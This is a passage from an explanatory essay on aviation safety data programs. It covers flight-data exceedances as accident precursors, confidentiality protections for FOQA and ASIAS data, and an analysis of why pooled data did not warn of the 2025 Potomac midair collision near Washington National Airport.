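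The Bedford accident supports a version of this idea. The crew habitually skipped checklists, which explains why they were likely to forget the gust lock and why they didn't discover the mistake. The recorder had captured one result of that habit for months before the accident that killed them. The NTSB also cites its earlier study of major accidents between 1978 and 1990, which found that crews had skipped or botched a checklist in six of the ten takeoff accidents. In two of the six, the trim was wrong; in two, the flaps weren't extended; in one, the crew had misused the engine anti-ice system; and in one, the controls were locked. Darby similarly points to a strong association between high-energy approaches and aircraft running off runways.

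Sceptics can reply that most flights with these features end safely. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49% of which included at least one intentional departure from procedure. Even if every accident flight included such a departure, a flight with one would be only about twice as risky as the average flight (1/0.49), so departures are not much help in identifying dangerous flights.

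The same calculation gives a very different result for a more specific event, a flight with no control check at all, which described only 2.03% of the business flights. If every takeoff with locked controls came from that group, a flight in it would have about 49 times the average risk of that type of accident. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against relying on broad counts of minor rule-breaking, but a weaker one against monitoring a precursor that removes a particular safeguard.

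A disaster can also depend on a condition that was absent from the minor events before it. The elevators had moved normally on all 175 earlier takeoffs, so the recordings gave no sign that this crew would ever try to take off with the lock on. An analyst could have seen that one safeguard was missing, but not that another, the interlock, was too weak, because the interlock only comes into play when the lock is engaged.

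An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving personal injury record as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing slips and falls does little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid.

Whether an exceedance is a useful precursor depends on how it could lead to an accident. Skipping a control check clearly could, because the crew is then less likely to discover that the controls are locked, while a slightly fast climb at a safe height may have no plausible path to anything serious. A low exceedance rate is reassuring only about the accident paths that the monitoring covers. If the Bedford operator had monitored only approaches and landings, its figures could have looked excellent until its aircraft crashed on takeoff.

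## Who sees the data, and why do airlines share it?

A recording that shows a pilot flying 20 knots too fast at 500 feet could get her fired, lead the FAA to act against her airline, or end up in a newspaper. American airlines and pilots' unions worried about all of this in the 1990s, and because monitoring was voluntary, either side could block a program by refusing to take part. They have taken part because of promises about who sees the data and how it may be used.

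Inside the airline, pilots are protected mainly by the gatekeeper, who can identify the crew of a flight. The analysts who review exceedances don't see crew names. Suppose they find a flight that banked to 62 degrees, a serious exceedance. They check that the reading is real, then ask the gatekeeper to find out what happened. She looks up the crew, phones the captain and reports back that the aircraft had hit the wake of a larger one. The analysts can then explain the exceedance without the chief pilot ever learning whose flight it was.

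After the preliminary check, the airline makes the anonymity permanent. It has to delete the names and also the flight number and date, which anyone with a crew roster could use to recover the names.

De-identification removes some information the airline could use. If the anonymous data for a month contain ten fast approaches, the airline can't tell whether ten captains flew one each or one captain flew all ten, unless the gatekeeper noticed before the names were removed. The airline might need to change its training syllabus if ten captains were involved, but would probably need to talk to the captain if it was only one.

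Anonymity also needs a crowd. The Bedford operator had two regular pilots, so deleting their names would have hidden nothing.

### Flying to satisfy the monitor

An airline could drop these protections and punish pilots for their exceedances. One argument for this is that the Bedford crew's passengers would surely have wanted somebody to stop the crew from skipping their checks.

A pilot can avoid an exceedance without flying more safely. Suppose an airline fines its pilots for hard landings. A worried pilot could hold the aircraft just above the runway until it settles gently. At 135 knots, three extra seconds in the air use up almost 700 feet of runway. The hard-landing rate would fall, but the airline's aircraft would be more likely to run off the end of a short or wet runway. The airline would notice the added risk only if it also measured where each aircraft touched down.

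CASA warns that tight thresholds may lead pilots to fly to satisfy the software, and that risk is greater when an exceedance costs them money. Punishment would also discourage pilots from explaining what happened, and the recording can't replace their explanation.

The bulletin study at the FAA office is some evidence that feedback can work without punishment, but it had no comparison group of pilots who faced penalties, so it can't show whether penalties would have worked better or worse.

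### Protection from the regulator

Airlines and pilot associations also told the FAA that they would stop taking part unless it wrote their protection from enforcement into its regulations. Congress ordered it to do so in April 2000. Under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from an approved program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA had first proposed to rule out only punitive action, leaving it free to use the data for remedial action, but the final rule covers both.

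The rule applies only to the FAA, so an airline's promise not to discipline its own pilots has to come from its agreement with them. The rule also protects only the data, so the FAA could still pursue a pilot for the same act if it learned about it from an air traffic controller.

In return for this protection, the airline has to submit a plan for the FAA's approval, report each correction it makes because of the data, and supply aggregate data. These are statistics from many flights, such as the average of the highest descent rates below 2,000 feet for each aircraft type at each airport. Because the FAA doesn't receive data on individual flights, it left the airline primarily responsible for deciding whether something needs fixing. If the airline ignores a problem that shows up in its data, the FAA can withdraw approval. The airline then loses protection for any data it collects afterwards,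 but the data it has already collected stay protected.

How much the exception for deliberate acts covers depends on how the FAA interprets "deliberate". A pilot who skips a check out of habit has, in one sense, done it deliberately. If the FAA used that sense, the exception would remove protection from much of the practical drift that monitoring is supposed to reveal, since people who have drifted usually know they are not following the written procedure. If "deliberate" meant something closer to wilful disregard for safety, the rule would protect most drift, but it might also protect some pilots whom the public would like to see grounded.

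### Protection from the public

Statistics that an airline gives to the FAA become government records, which anyone can normally request under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), which updates an order from April 2003, exempts them. The exemption covers recordings from individual aircraft, the identities of pilots, a single airline's aggregate data, the reports an airline writes about its own data and the corrections it makes.

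More than a year after the 2001 rule took effect, US airlines with approved programs were still so afraid of disclosure that they had not let even their aggregate data leave the premises. The FAA accepted that this order alone might not reassure them, because an employee could release data by mistake. It planned to expand the sharing in steps and prove at each one that the protection worked.

The FAA kept several exceptions. It may release summaries that don't identify any airline or pilot, to explain a rule change or to warn others about a problem they need to fix. It may name the operators that have approved programs. It may also release data to support enforcement in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. One commenter wanted the order to protect any other information that airlines sent with their flight data. The FAA refused because airlines could then have shielded almost anything by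 sending it with the data.

The order applies to the FAA and any other agency that receives the data from it. It doesn't cover copies the airline keeps, so on its own it wouldn't stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over recordings in a lawsuit. Written safety reports from airline staff have a similar exemption, which the FAA expanded in its *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023).

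In October 2026 the FAA extended its protection of the data to discussions about them. According to the aviation news site AVweb, the FAA's new order covers information that members voluntarily provide through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry that looks for risks across the country's airspace. The protected material includes safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records, and may remain protected indefinitely. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse or some other misconduct. The FAA may still publish summaries that don't identify anyone.

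The FAA had proposed the order in August 2025, and the trade association NATA (2025) wrote in support, arguing plausibly that the safety teams depend on companies' proprietary data. But the order also covers information about whether members have made the safety improvements the team recommended. Many of these improvements are voluntary, so outsiders now have one less way to find out whether airlines did what they had agreed to do.

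### Sharing with competitors

An airline that pools its data also has to worry about its competitors. In May 2008, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafety World* counted 20 US airlines that routinely analysed flight data and 61 that had a process for acting on pilots' written reports. Until that year, none of these airlines had a robust way to compare its figures with the industry's.

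The FAA and the industry launched ASIAS in October 2007 to make such comparisons possible. The ASIAS website lists seven airlines as founding signatories, while *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* (McCollum) quotes the program's manager at MITRE, the non-profit that runs the analysis, as saying that four airlines first agreed to share data. By the time of that article, 46 airlines were contributing data, and they accounted for over 99% of US airline operations.

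In a report to Congress, FAA (2020) describes MITRE as the "trusted third party". Airlines would not give sensitive recordings to the regulator or to each other, so they gave them to MITRE, which doesn't compete with them. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can access that data directly. In the early years, the recordings stayed on the airlines' own servers, and analysts sent queries to those servers.

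MITRE isn't fully independent of the regulator. It does this work through a federally funded research center, and by its own account it had worked with the FAA for decades before ASIAS. Its neutrality depends on having no commercial interest in the data and on agreements that limit how it may use them.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a memorandum bars the parties from using the non-public data to measure the performance or safety of any single contributor. Outside ASIAS work, FAA analysts could see only aggregate or de-identified information.

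An executive board with members from the FAA and the industry approved policy and decided which studies could go ahead. A working group could follow a related lead if the board's original permission covered it, but otherwise had to ask again. The board also helped decide what investigators could publish. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, ice in the fuel system causes a jet to land short of the runway, and the NTSB wants to compare that flight with the experience of many airlines. The board would probably agree, because the comparison is about how an aircraft system behaves and doesn't rank any airline or crew.

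ASIAS joined the US Aviation Safety Team in 2024 (its own website calls the partnership the US Aerospace Safety Team). A working group now assesses possible problems first, and another team decides whether to enter them in a national register and study them further.

Removing airlines' names from pooled figures doesn't always hide whose they are. Suppose only two airlines fly a given aircraft type into an airport, and the pooled figures show 50 unstable approaches out of 2,000. One airline knows it flew 1,000 of the approaches and that 15 of those were unstable. It can subtract and learn that its competitor had 35 in the other 1,000. A pool can prevent this by publishing a figure only when several airlines have contributed to it, but then it can publish little about airports that few airlines serve.

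### What ASIAS does with the data

ASIAS held fewer than a million flight records in 2007. By the FAA's 2020 count, it held over 31 million, along with 500,000 safety reports from pilots, controllers and others. It also holds radar tracks, weather observations and the reports that controllers must file about certain events.

For years, analysts studied most of these sources separately. The flight data might show that an aircraft had strayed from its route, and a pilot's report might describe confusion about a clearance, but nobody could tell whether the two were about the same flight. In 2015 the participants agreed to let ASIAS combine their data flight by flight, a process the program calls fusion. The software first joins the radar tracks into one path from departure to arrival, then attaches the flight recording, any written reports and the weather.

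Fusion makes anonymity harder to keep. Someone could use a path, a runway and a gust of wind at a particular minute to identify a flight on public tracking websites. According to the FAA, ASIAS encrypts and removes flight-specific information before it fuses the sources. The program took eight years to get participants to agree to fusion, which suggests how cautious they were. One early benefit was a 2021 study of abnormal signals from instrument landing systems, which ASIAS says it could not have done without fused data.

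ASIAS does four main kinds of work with these data.

| Kind of work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known-risk monitoring | To follow the rates of events already connected with accidents | Measures of precursors to loss of control, developed in 2012 |
| Benchmarks | To let an airline compare its rate with an anonymous average | First available in 2010 |
| Directed studies | To find out what causes a problem that affects many operators | Terrain warnings, completed in 2008 |
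| Search for unknown hazards | To find dangers that nobody has defined yet | Machine learning applied to pooled data, and tips from people in the field |

As in the business-jet program, a benchmark helps an airline tell its own problems from shared ones, such as a new arrival procedure that makes every airline's approaches less stable. But only the airline is supposed to use the comparison to judge its performance. If it does nothing about a bad result, its competitors won't know, and the memorandum bars the other parties from using the pooled data to single it out.

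### From a false alarm to a remedy

The first directed study was about terrain warnings, the alarms that sound in an airliner when it seems likely to hit the ground. Pilots thought some of these alarms near hills and mountains were wrong or too cautious. False alarms are dangerous because a crew that has heard several may be slow to react to a real one.

The analysts couldn't rely on the pilots' word alone that an alarm was false, since a crew that has lost track of its position may also think the alarm is wrong. A recording shows that the alarm sounded and what the aircraft did next, but not necessarily why the aircraft was there. MITRE therefore combined several sources of data and, as McCollum describes, identified factors that set off the alarm when the aircraft was not at risk.

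ASIAS finished the study in 2008 and passed the results to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government and industry partnership formed in 1997. ASIAS can find a problem, but it leaves the remedy to teams like CAST. In 2009 CAST adopted three safety enhancements, its term for voluntary steps that it asks airlines, manufacturers or the FAA to take. The remedies in the studies McCollum describes include new airspace procedures, redesigned avionics and extra crew training. ASIAS then uses its measures to check whether a remedy is working. McCollum doesn't give the number of false alarms before and after the 2009 enhancements, so it is hard to judge how much they achieved.

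Other problems took much longer. Aircraft approaching two parallel runways at Denver kept triggering resolution advisories, the collision avoidance alerts that tell pilots to climb or descend. In 2022, after what ASIAS calls a decade-long effort, the airport got a new approach to one of the runways, angled 3 degrees away from the usual line. If the angled path met the usual line at the runway, it would add about 320 feet of sideways separation per nautical mile from the runway, or about 1,600 feet at five miles. The pooled data showed that the alerts clustered there, but changing the approach also required agreement about the risk and a new procedure, neither of which more data could have supplied.

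The largest improvement in the safety record of US airlines came before ASIAS existed. CAST reported that the fatal accident rate fell by 83% in its first ten years, up to 2007, when it mainly studied past accidents. ASIAS was supposed to help after that, when there were too few accidents left to study. The strongest evidence that it did is a set of three enhancements from 2014 to address aircraft straying from their departure routes. According to ASIAS, these were the first enhancements that CAST adopted entirely on the basis of shared data, without a prior accident or incident. They show that the program can find a problem and get people to act on it, but they don't show how many accidents this prevented.

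### Can the pool find a hazard nobody has named?

Pilots already knew that the terrain alarms were a problem. Finding a hazard that nobody has thought of is much harder, and ASIAS has worked on it almost from the start. In *ASIAS Data Analysis Insights*, Melby (2009) told a NASA symposium that "vulnerability discovery" was already part of MITRE's work. Four years after ASIAS launched, two FAA officials responsible for the program told the Flight Safety Foundation that the limits on using airline data had not hampered the analysts, despite early concerns. But they listed discovering vulnerabilities among the most pressing challenges.

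An outside committee reached a similar view a decade later. After two fatal crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, of aircraft made in the United States, Congress asked for a review of how the country looks for emerging dangers. The National Academies' resulting report, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), praised CAST and ASIAS for identifying and monitoring precursors, and called their role in immediate safety management invaluable. But it found that they mostly monitored known issues by flagging exceedances, and that they might not be the best place to look for hazards that are unknown or still rare.

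Part of the problem was the membership, because the restrictions that make airlines willing to share also keep out people who might see something new in the data. The committee suggested rotating the experts whom member organisations send and bringing in outsiders who know the latest data-mining methods. The FAA paid for the study, and FAA and MITRE staff provided background information, so the committee had no obvious reason to be harsh.

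Better software would probably help, but it has the weaknesses of the anomaly detection methods discussed earlier, and it can find only what has left a trace in the recordings. The National Academies committee wanted to identify some dangers before they appeared in the data, such as those from air taxis, new fuels or software that depends on other software. It planned to use horizon scanning, in which people with different backgrounds hold structured discussions about weak signs of change. This method relies on judgement and will produce many worries that come to nothing.

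The two crashes behind the review, both of Boeing 737 MAXs, illustrate the difficulty. ASIAS studied the type for the risk of runaway stabilizer trim, in which the tail surface that balances the aircraft moves when it shouldn't, but according to its own timeline it did so in 2019, after the first crash. The committee also noted that the data contained too little about how flight control software was functioning.

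Its briefing also gives reasons why a single pool may not always be best. Merging data in different formats is slow and expensive, and the owners may not agree to it. Instead, each owner could analyse its own data with a common method and share only the results. This would expose less data, but analysts could not combine one company's flight recording with another organisation's radar track.

Europe's program, Data4Safety, has published its definition of an unstable approach, so an airline outside the program can apply it to its own flights. Worldwide sharing is less advanced. An ICAO working paper proposes that countries exchange standardised, anonymous rates of precursor events, partly because incomplete data on those events may weaken ICAO's global safety plan. These rates would be easier to share than recordings. They could show that unstable approaches are more common in one region than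 another, but they would be of little use for finding out why.

### What secrecy costs

An airline's gatekeeper can phone the crew to ask what happened, at least for the first few days, but an analyst who finds a cluster of odd departures in the pooled data can't. Written reports explain some flights, but most flights don't have one. The FAA's 2020 count included 500,000 reports, compared with 31 million recorded flights, so only about one flight in 60 would have a report even if each report concerned a different flight. For the rest, the analyst has to guess at the reasons from the track, the controls and the weather.

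Secrecy also keeps information from people who could fix the problem. In June 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on close calls, a few days after an airliner at Boston had to abandon its landing because another was taking off from an intersecting runway. AVweb reports that Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked the witnesses whether they were satisfied with the official data on near misses. Chris Sununu, who heads the trade group Airlines for America, answered that the data exist but the public sees only a small part of them. He said of near misses, "There are hundreds of them every single day." Outsiders can't check that figure, and it depends on how close two aircraft have to be to count as a near miss.

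Todd Hauptli, who heads the American Association of Airport Executives, told the senators that airports don't get all the information they would like from pilots and controllers. Many airports are public bodies subject to open-records laws, so others withhold reports from them for fear that the airports will have to publish them. But an airport can often do the most about a hazard on the ground. If pilots keep taking a wrong turn at the same taxiway, the airport can move a sign, repaint the markings or change how it trains drivers, but only if it hears about the wrong turns.

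The association wants Congress to forbid airports to disclose data from their safety management systems, except to certain FAA-certified operators. That might well get more reports to the airports, but a publicly owned airport that knew of a recurring hazard on its runways could be barred from telling the people who use them. A narrower law could protect the raw reports but still require airports to publish a summary of each hazard and what they did about it. The October order doesn't settle the matter, because it covers information shared through the US Aviation Safety Team and its member groups, and the reports airports lack would have to come directly from the airlines, pilots and controllers who use their runways.

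## Why did the shared data not prevent the 2025 collision over the Potomac?

On the night of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile southeast of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet had left the approach to runway 1 to circle across the river to runway 33, a switch that controllers often requested to make space between arrivals. The helicopter was flying down the east bank of the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. When a controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, the instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which made his crew responsible for staying clear. He had probably mistaken other lights for the jet's, according to the NTSB's *Midair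 Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

Even a helicopter that followed the chart exactly, at 200 feet over the shoreline, would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and the gap shrank farther out over the river. Duncan and Aratani report in *FAA permanently shuts helicopter route where Black Hawk struck airliner* that a Washington Post review put the gap at as little as 15 feet. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet low because several small errors, each within tolerance, added up. A crew that saw 200 feet on such an altimeter would be at about 300 feet, higher than a jet crossing the shoreline at 275.

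US airlines had been pooling their data in ASIAS for 17 years when the collision happened. Yet PSA, the pilots' union, the controllers' union and the FAA told investigators that their safety data had not alerted them to a heightened risk of a midair collision at the airport.

### What the data contained

After the crash, the NTSB formed a group to find out what each data source had contained. The table lists the group's raw counts for the area around the airport.

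| Source | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data reviewed by ASIAS | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 encounters in which an airliner and a helicopter were within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, in 944,179 commercial operations |
| Airlines' flight recordings, pooled in ASIAS | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters |
| PDARS, an FAA system that stores flight tracks | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, and 348 within 500 feet, between airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 |
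| PDARS, helicopter altitudes | Jan 2024 – Jan 2025 | 260 of 523 flights above the limit at some point on the northern segment of Route 4 |
| ARIA, an FAA system that screens radar data for risky encounters | Jun 2022 – May 2025 | 874 encounters flagged for review |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters, in 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 close calls between helicopters and airplanes, in 520 reports |
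| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 close calls between helicopters and airplanes, in 172,518 reports |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | None near the airport |

The raw counts are safer to use than some of the averages published with them. For example, the NTSB reports an average of 5.6 a month for the 348 closest PDARS encounters, but the average over the stated 86 months is about 4.

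The 15,214 encounters were about one for every 62 operations, but most were probably not near misses. A helicopter crew that has an airliner in sight may pass much closer to it than a controller would otherwise allow, and radar doesn't show whether the crew saw it. Only 210 of the encounters were within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and only 85 were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The airliner was arriving in all 85.

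Airline pilots filed about 18 written reports a year on close calls with helicopters, while the radar data contained about 390 encounters a month under the widest definition. Pilots couldn't report helicopters they never noticed, and they had little reason to report ones they kept in sight.

However, some of the reports described what was going wrong. One pilot changed course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter. Another, arriving on runway 33, wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the airplane and then appeared to turn right into its path. Other reports described helicopters above their altitude limits and controllers handling helicopters and airliners at the same time. All these conditions were present on the night of the collision.

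### Alerts that could not sound

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which uses signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft to calculate whether they are on a collision course. It first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with a mark on the display. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. During a landing, the software switches off some of these alerts.

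| Height above ground on descent | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Above 900 feet | Spoken and displayed | Available |
| 400 to 900 feet | Spoken and displayed | Suppressed |
| Below 400 feet | Displayed only | Suppressed |

The designers suppressed resolution advisories below 900 feet because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering them in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit to take advantage of this.

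An airliner on a three-degree approach descends through 900 feet about 2.8 nautical miles from the runway. At 135 knots, its crew cannot receive a resolution advisory for the last 75 seconds of flight. Helicopters on Route 4 were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet, so an airliner less than 400 feet above one would be below 600 feet. Airliner crews could therefore never receive a resolution advisory in the most dangerous encounters on that route. The crew of flight 5342 received only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before the collision, and PSA had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

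The missing alerts also made the airport look safer in the data. Between February 2020 and February 2025 it had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and it ranked 114th of 257 airports. An analyst using this measure to choose airports to study would have had no reason to pick Washington. If helicopters had moved from an area where airliners flew at 1,200 feet to one where they flew at 400, the rate would have fallen as the danger increased.

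ASIAS had used resolution advisories to identify some risk near two bridges, one upriver of the airport and one downriver, but it couldn't detect the same pattern closer to the airport.

The national analyses also obscured the helicopter advisories by combining all the traffic at each airport and not looking at local helicopters separately. Helicopters caused 78 resolution advisories in four years, or about 0.7 per 10,000 operations at the traffic levels in the ASIAS count. If helicopters had caused twice as many, the airport's overall rate would have risen from 13.9 to about 14.6, still well below the national average. The FAA's acting deputy head of air traffic operations told investigators that the national analyses had not identified the airport as an outlier.

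Traffic advisories could have filled the gap, because TCAS continues to issue them at low altitude. Helicopters caused 68 recorded traffic advisories for every resolution advisory. But about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to record traffic advisories. If those airliners received them at the same rate as the others, helicopters caused over 10,000 in four years.

Still, the incomplete recordings are only a small part of the explanation, because the half that airlines did record came to 111 a month. A bigger obstacle was that traffic advisories seemed routine. A helicopter crew could set one off by passing below an airliner they were watching, so analysts couldn't treat each one as a near miss. PSA included resolution advisories in its index of flight safety and required pilots to report them, but it didn't require reports of traffic advisories. A conflict below 900 feet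 produced no resolution advisory, so pilots didn't have to report it. If an analyst had compared the recordings with the compulsory reports, the two would have agreed, but only because both left out the same events.

### How close is too close?

In the weeks after the crash, ASIAS gave investigators its first estimates of how often helicopters and airliners had come close to each other. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that these estimates conflicted with later ones. Investigators asked how the FAA defined a close encounter and learned that it had no standard definition. The count from the ASIAS radar data could be 15,214, 210 or 85, depending on the distances used to define a close encounter.

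Without a standard definition, nobody could tell whether Washington was worse than other airports or getting worse over time. An analyst would need a comparable count from Chicago or Los Angeles to judge whether Washington's 15,214 was unusually high.

The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which two aircraft could have collided because they came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a crew member reports a collision hazard. Its database contained only 30 such events near the airport from January 1987 to March 2021. PDARS data included 348 encounters within 500 feet in about seven years, on just two helicopter routes. Distance alone doesn't prove that a collision was possible, but the difference suggests that most of these encounters never reached the database. The FAA stopped adding to the public version in 2021 because of a software change.

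ARIA came closest to an objective measure of risk. It identifies aircraft within 8.33 nautical miles of each other and calculates an index from how close they are, how close they will get and how fast they are converging. A lower index means a higher risk. When the index falls below a set threshold, ARIA sends the encounter to FAA reviewers.

The reviewers received records of 874 of these encounters from the Washington area in three years and classified none as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, their reviews were subjective and focused mostly on whether people had followed the rules. An FAA safety manager acknowledged that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision differently. The reviewers also didn't normally look for voluntary reports about the same encounter, so they could miss a pilot's account of being frightened by it.

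An encounter under visual separation could comply with the rules however close the aircraft came, so looking for violations was a poor way to find the danger the practice created. The NTSB later concluded that long reliance on visual separation had caused a drift in how controllers and helicopter crews worked. The drift resembles Rasmussen's migration toward the safety boundary more than Snook's practical drift, because much of it happened within the written procedures.

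The FAA also started a process in 2022 to look for patterns across many encounters. It stopped the process after three months to revise it and had not introduced it nationwide by the time of the final report.

### Late figures and missing helicopters

PSA reviewed its ASIAS dashboards every month, but its data took three to six months to appear there. This delay would matter a great deal for a new hazard, and an airline may also need months to tell a real rise from chance. But the delay doesn't explain why nobody found a hazard that controllers had described in 2013.

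The dashboards also had the usual weakness of peer comparison. Every airline landing on runway 33 crossed the same helicopter route, so PSA could look normal however dangerous the route was. PSA also had no access to the distances in ARIA or PDARS.

Delay made it harder to identify the helicopters involved. Ground receivers picked up 366 resolution advisories within 10 nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Analysts later tried to identify the other aircraft, but could do so confidently in only 123 cases. Of these, 56 involved helicopters, nearly all from police or medical operators.

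A helicopter without TCAS gets no alert when it triggers one in an airliner, so its crew may never learn how close the two aircraft came. The FAA had no routine way of telling them. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning of its part in these alerts. That is a single case, but it suggests that simply passing on existing information could have reduced some of the risk.

The military made 10,990 of the 13,866 helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months to the end of January 2025. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and had no flight data monitoring program for its helicopters. It analysed Black Hawk recordings only for maintenance. Defense Department policy required a monitoring program, but an Army official told investigators that the department had declined to fund it. An earlier Army project to make more use of aircraft data had stalled.

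On the northern segment of Route 4, 260 of 523 flights went above the 200-foot limit at least once, and 17% of all recorded positions were above it. About 40 flights a month used the segment, so a monitoring program should have needed only a few weeks of recordings to show that exceeding the limit was normal.

An exceedance this common can show that a route is unsafe as designed, though it can't single out the dangerous flights. Route 4 relied on helicopters staying below a low ceiling, but half of them flew above it. Several Army pilots believed that the ceiling kept them clear of aircraft landing on runway 33, but a helicopter at the ceiling had little more than 70 feet of clearance. An Army instructor told the NTSB's hearing that being 50 or 70 feet off an altitude would not reasonably be expected to lead to catastrophe.

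The Army's recordings might have understated the problem if they had used the same pressure readings as the altimeters. But the NTSB thinks monitoring would probably have revealed the exceedances and led the Army to ask why they were so common. It might also have shown the Army that the altimeters' permitted error was too large for the route.

Written reports didn't make up for the missing recordings. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade's one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could spend only half his time on flight safety.

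### The controllers who did see it

In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the 2025 accident. Controllers in the airport's tower then formed a working group on helicopters. Former members told investigators that the group proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295 and away from the approach to runway 33. One said he knew of no formal reply, and another remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB couldn't obtain any documents about the requests or the replies, so this account depends on the former members' memories.

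The group tried a smaller change in 2022. It used ARIA reports to identify three places with a higher risk of collision and asked the FAA to mark them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was the place where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The FAA accepted the group's changes to helicopter zones, which dealt with noise complaints, but rejected the hotspots because its charting rules used that term for hazards on the ground.

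The FAA's own screening software had flagged risky encounters, and controllers had used them to mark the site of the later collision on a map. This was a failure to act on a known danger, though other organisations could not see the danger.

| Organisation | What it could see | What it did before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tower controllers | Daily traffic, near misses and ARIA reports | Asked the FAA to move the route and mark the hotspots |
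| FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control | Nearly all the sources | Found no unusual risk and kept the route |
| ASIAS | Pooled recordings and reports, with access to radar data | Noticed alerts near two bridges but did not actively monitor the ARIA distances |
| PSA Airlines | Its own recordings and reports, and ASIAS comparisons | Watched the airport mainly for hazards on the ground |
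| Army | Very little | Recorded no near misses there |

In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford told a Senate subcommittee that the problem "was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it. That fairly describes how the FAA handled the controllers' proposals, but it fits PSA and the Army less well, because they lacked the most useful data. Even within the FAA, the lack of data and the failure to act probably reinforced each other. The controllers could point to specific encounters, but they had no agreed measure to show that their airport was unusually dangerous, and it looked ordinary in the national figures. A manager who didn't want to move the route could use those figures as support.

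Some people at the tower may also have stopped reporting problems. A former quality control specialist there told the NTSB that management often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. Controllers still working there said they felt comfortable reporting. Both accounts could be true, because the controllers' voluntary reports went through a protected system, while the specialist took her concerns directly to managers.

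### Was the danger obvious only afterwards?

Helicopters near runway 33 are easy to find in the data for an investigator who already knows to look for them, but before the crash an analyst would have had to pick them out from among many other hazards at hundreds of airports. Only about 0.5% of the airline pilots' reports about Washington concerned close calls with helicopters. The airport's resolution advisory rate was below average, and PSA seemed to have better reason to worry about aircraft taking wrong turns on the ground. Other places probably looked just as worrying in the data and have never had a collision.

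The encounters also kept ending safely. That record was too short to prove that visual separation worked, though it would have been natural to take it as proof. The ASIAS count covers 944,179 commercial operations without a collision. By the calculation used earlier for the Bedford crew, a record of that length still allows a rate of about 3 collisions in 944,179 operations, or nearly one a year at that level of traffic.

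The hindsight objection is a persuasive defense of ASIAS, which would have had to find this hazard by searching through all its data. It is a much weaker defense of the FAA's decisions on Route 4, because controllers had told the agency in advance where the danger was. The FAA could also have calculated the 75-foot gap from the helicopter chart and the slope of the approach, without any data on encounters. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter charts, but the agency couldn't produce records of any reviews for the Washington chart.

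It is unclear how many similar warnings the FAA receives from other towers, or how many concern places where no accident ever happens. If there are hundreds, it can't redesign the airspace for each one. But marking a hotspot on a chart would have been easy and done little harm even if the warning had been wrong, whereas moving the route might have increased noise or created security problems.

The FAA's work since the crash also shows that analysts could find this kind of risk in its data once they looked for it. Bedford testified that the agency had searched the country for places where helicopters routinely cross the paths of arriving and departing aircraft. It found that busy airspace relied on visual separation in conditions where that wasn't enough. By then analysts knew what to look for, but the 2013 near miss could have prompted the same search.

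### What has changed since

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, several of them about data. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they happen. The FAA collects the radar data itself, so it could build this database without releasing the recordings that airlines share in confidence. The NTSB also wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near midair collision or resolution advisory soon enough for them to investigate it. And it asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to check whether air traffic facilities share safety data with the operators around them, and to publish the results.

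The NTSB recommended that the Army use flight data monitoring for helicopters that fly in US airspace and regularly check that the recorded data are accurate. It also asked the Army to find out why pilots rarely file safety reports and to set up a flight safety organisation with its own resources, separate from occupational health.

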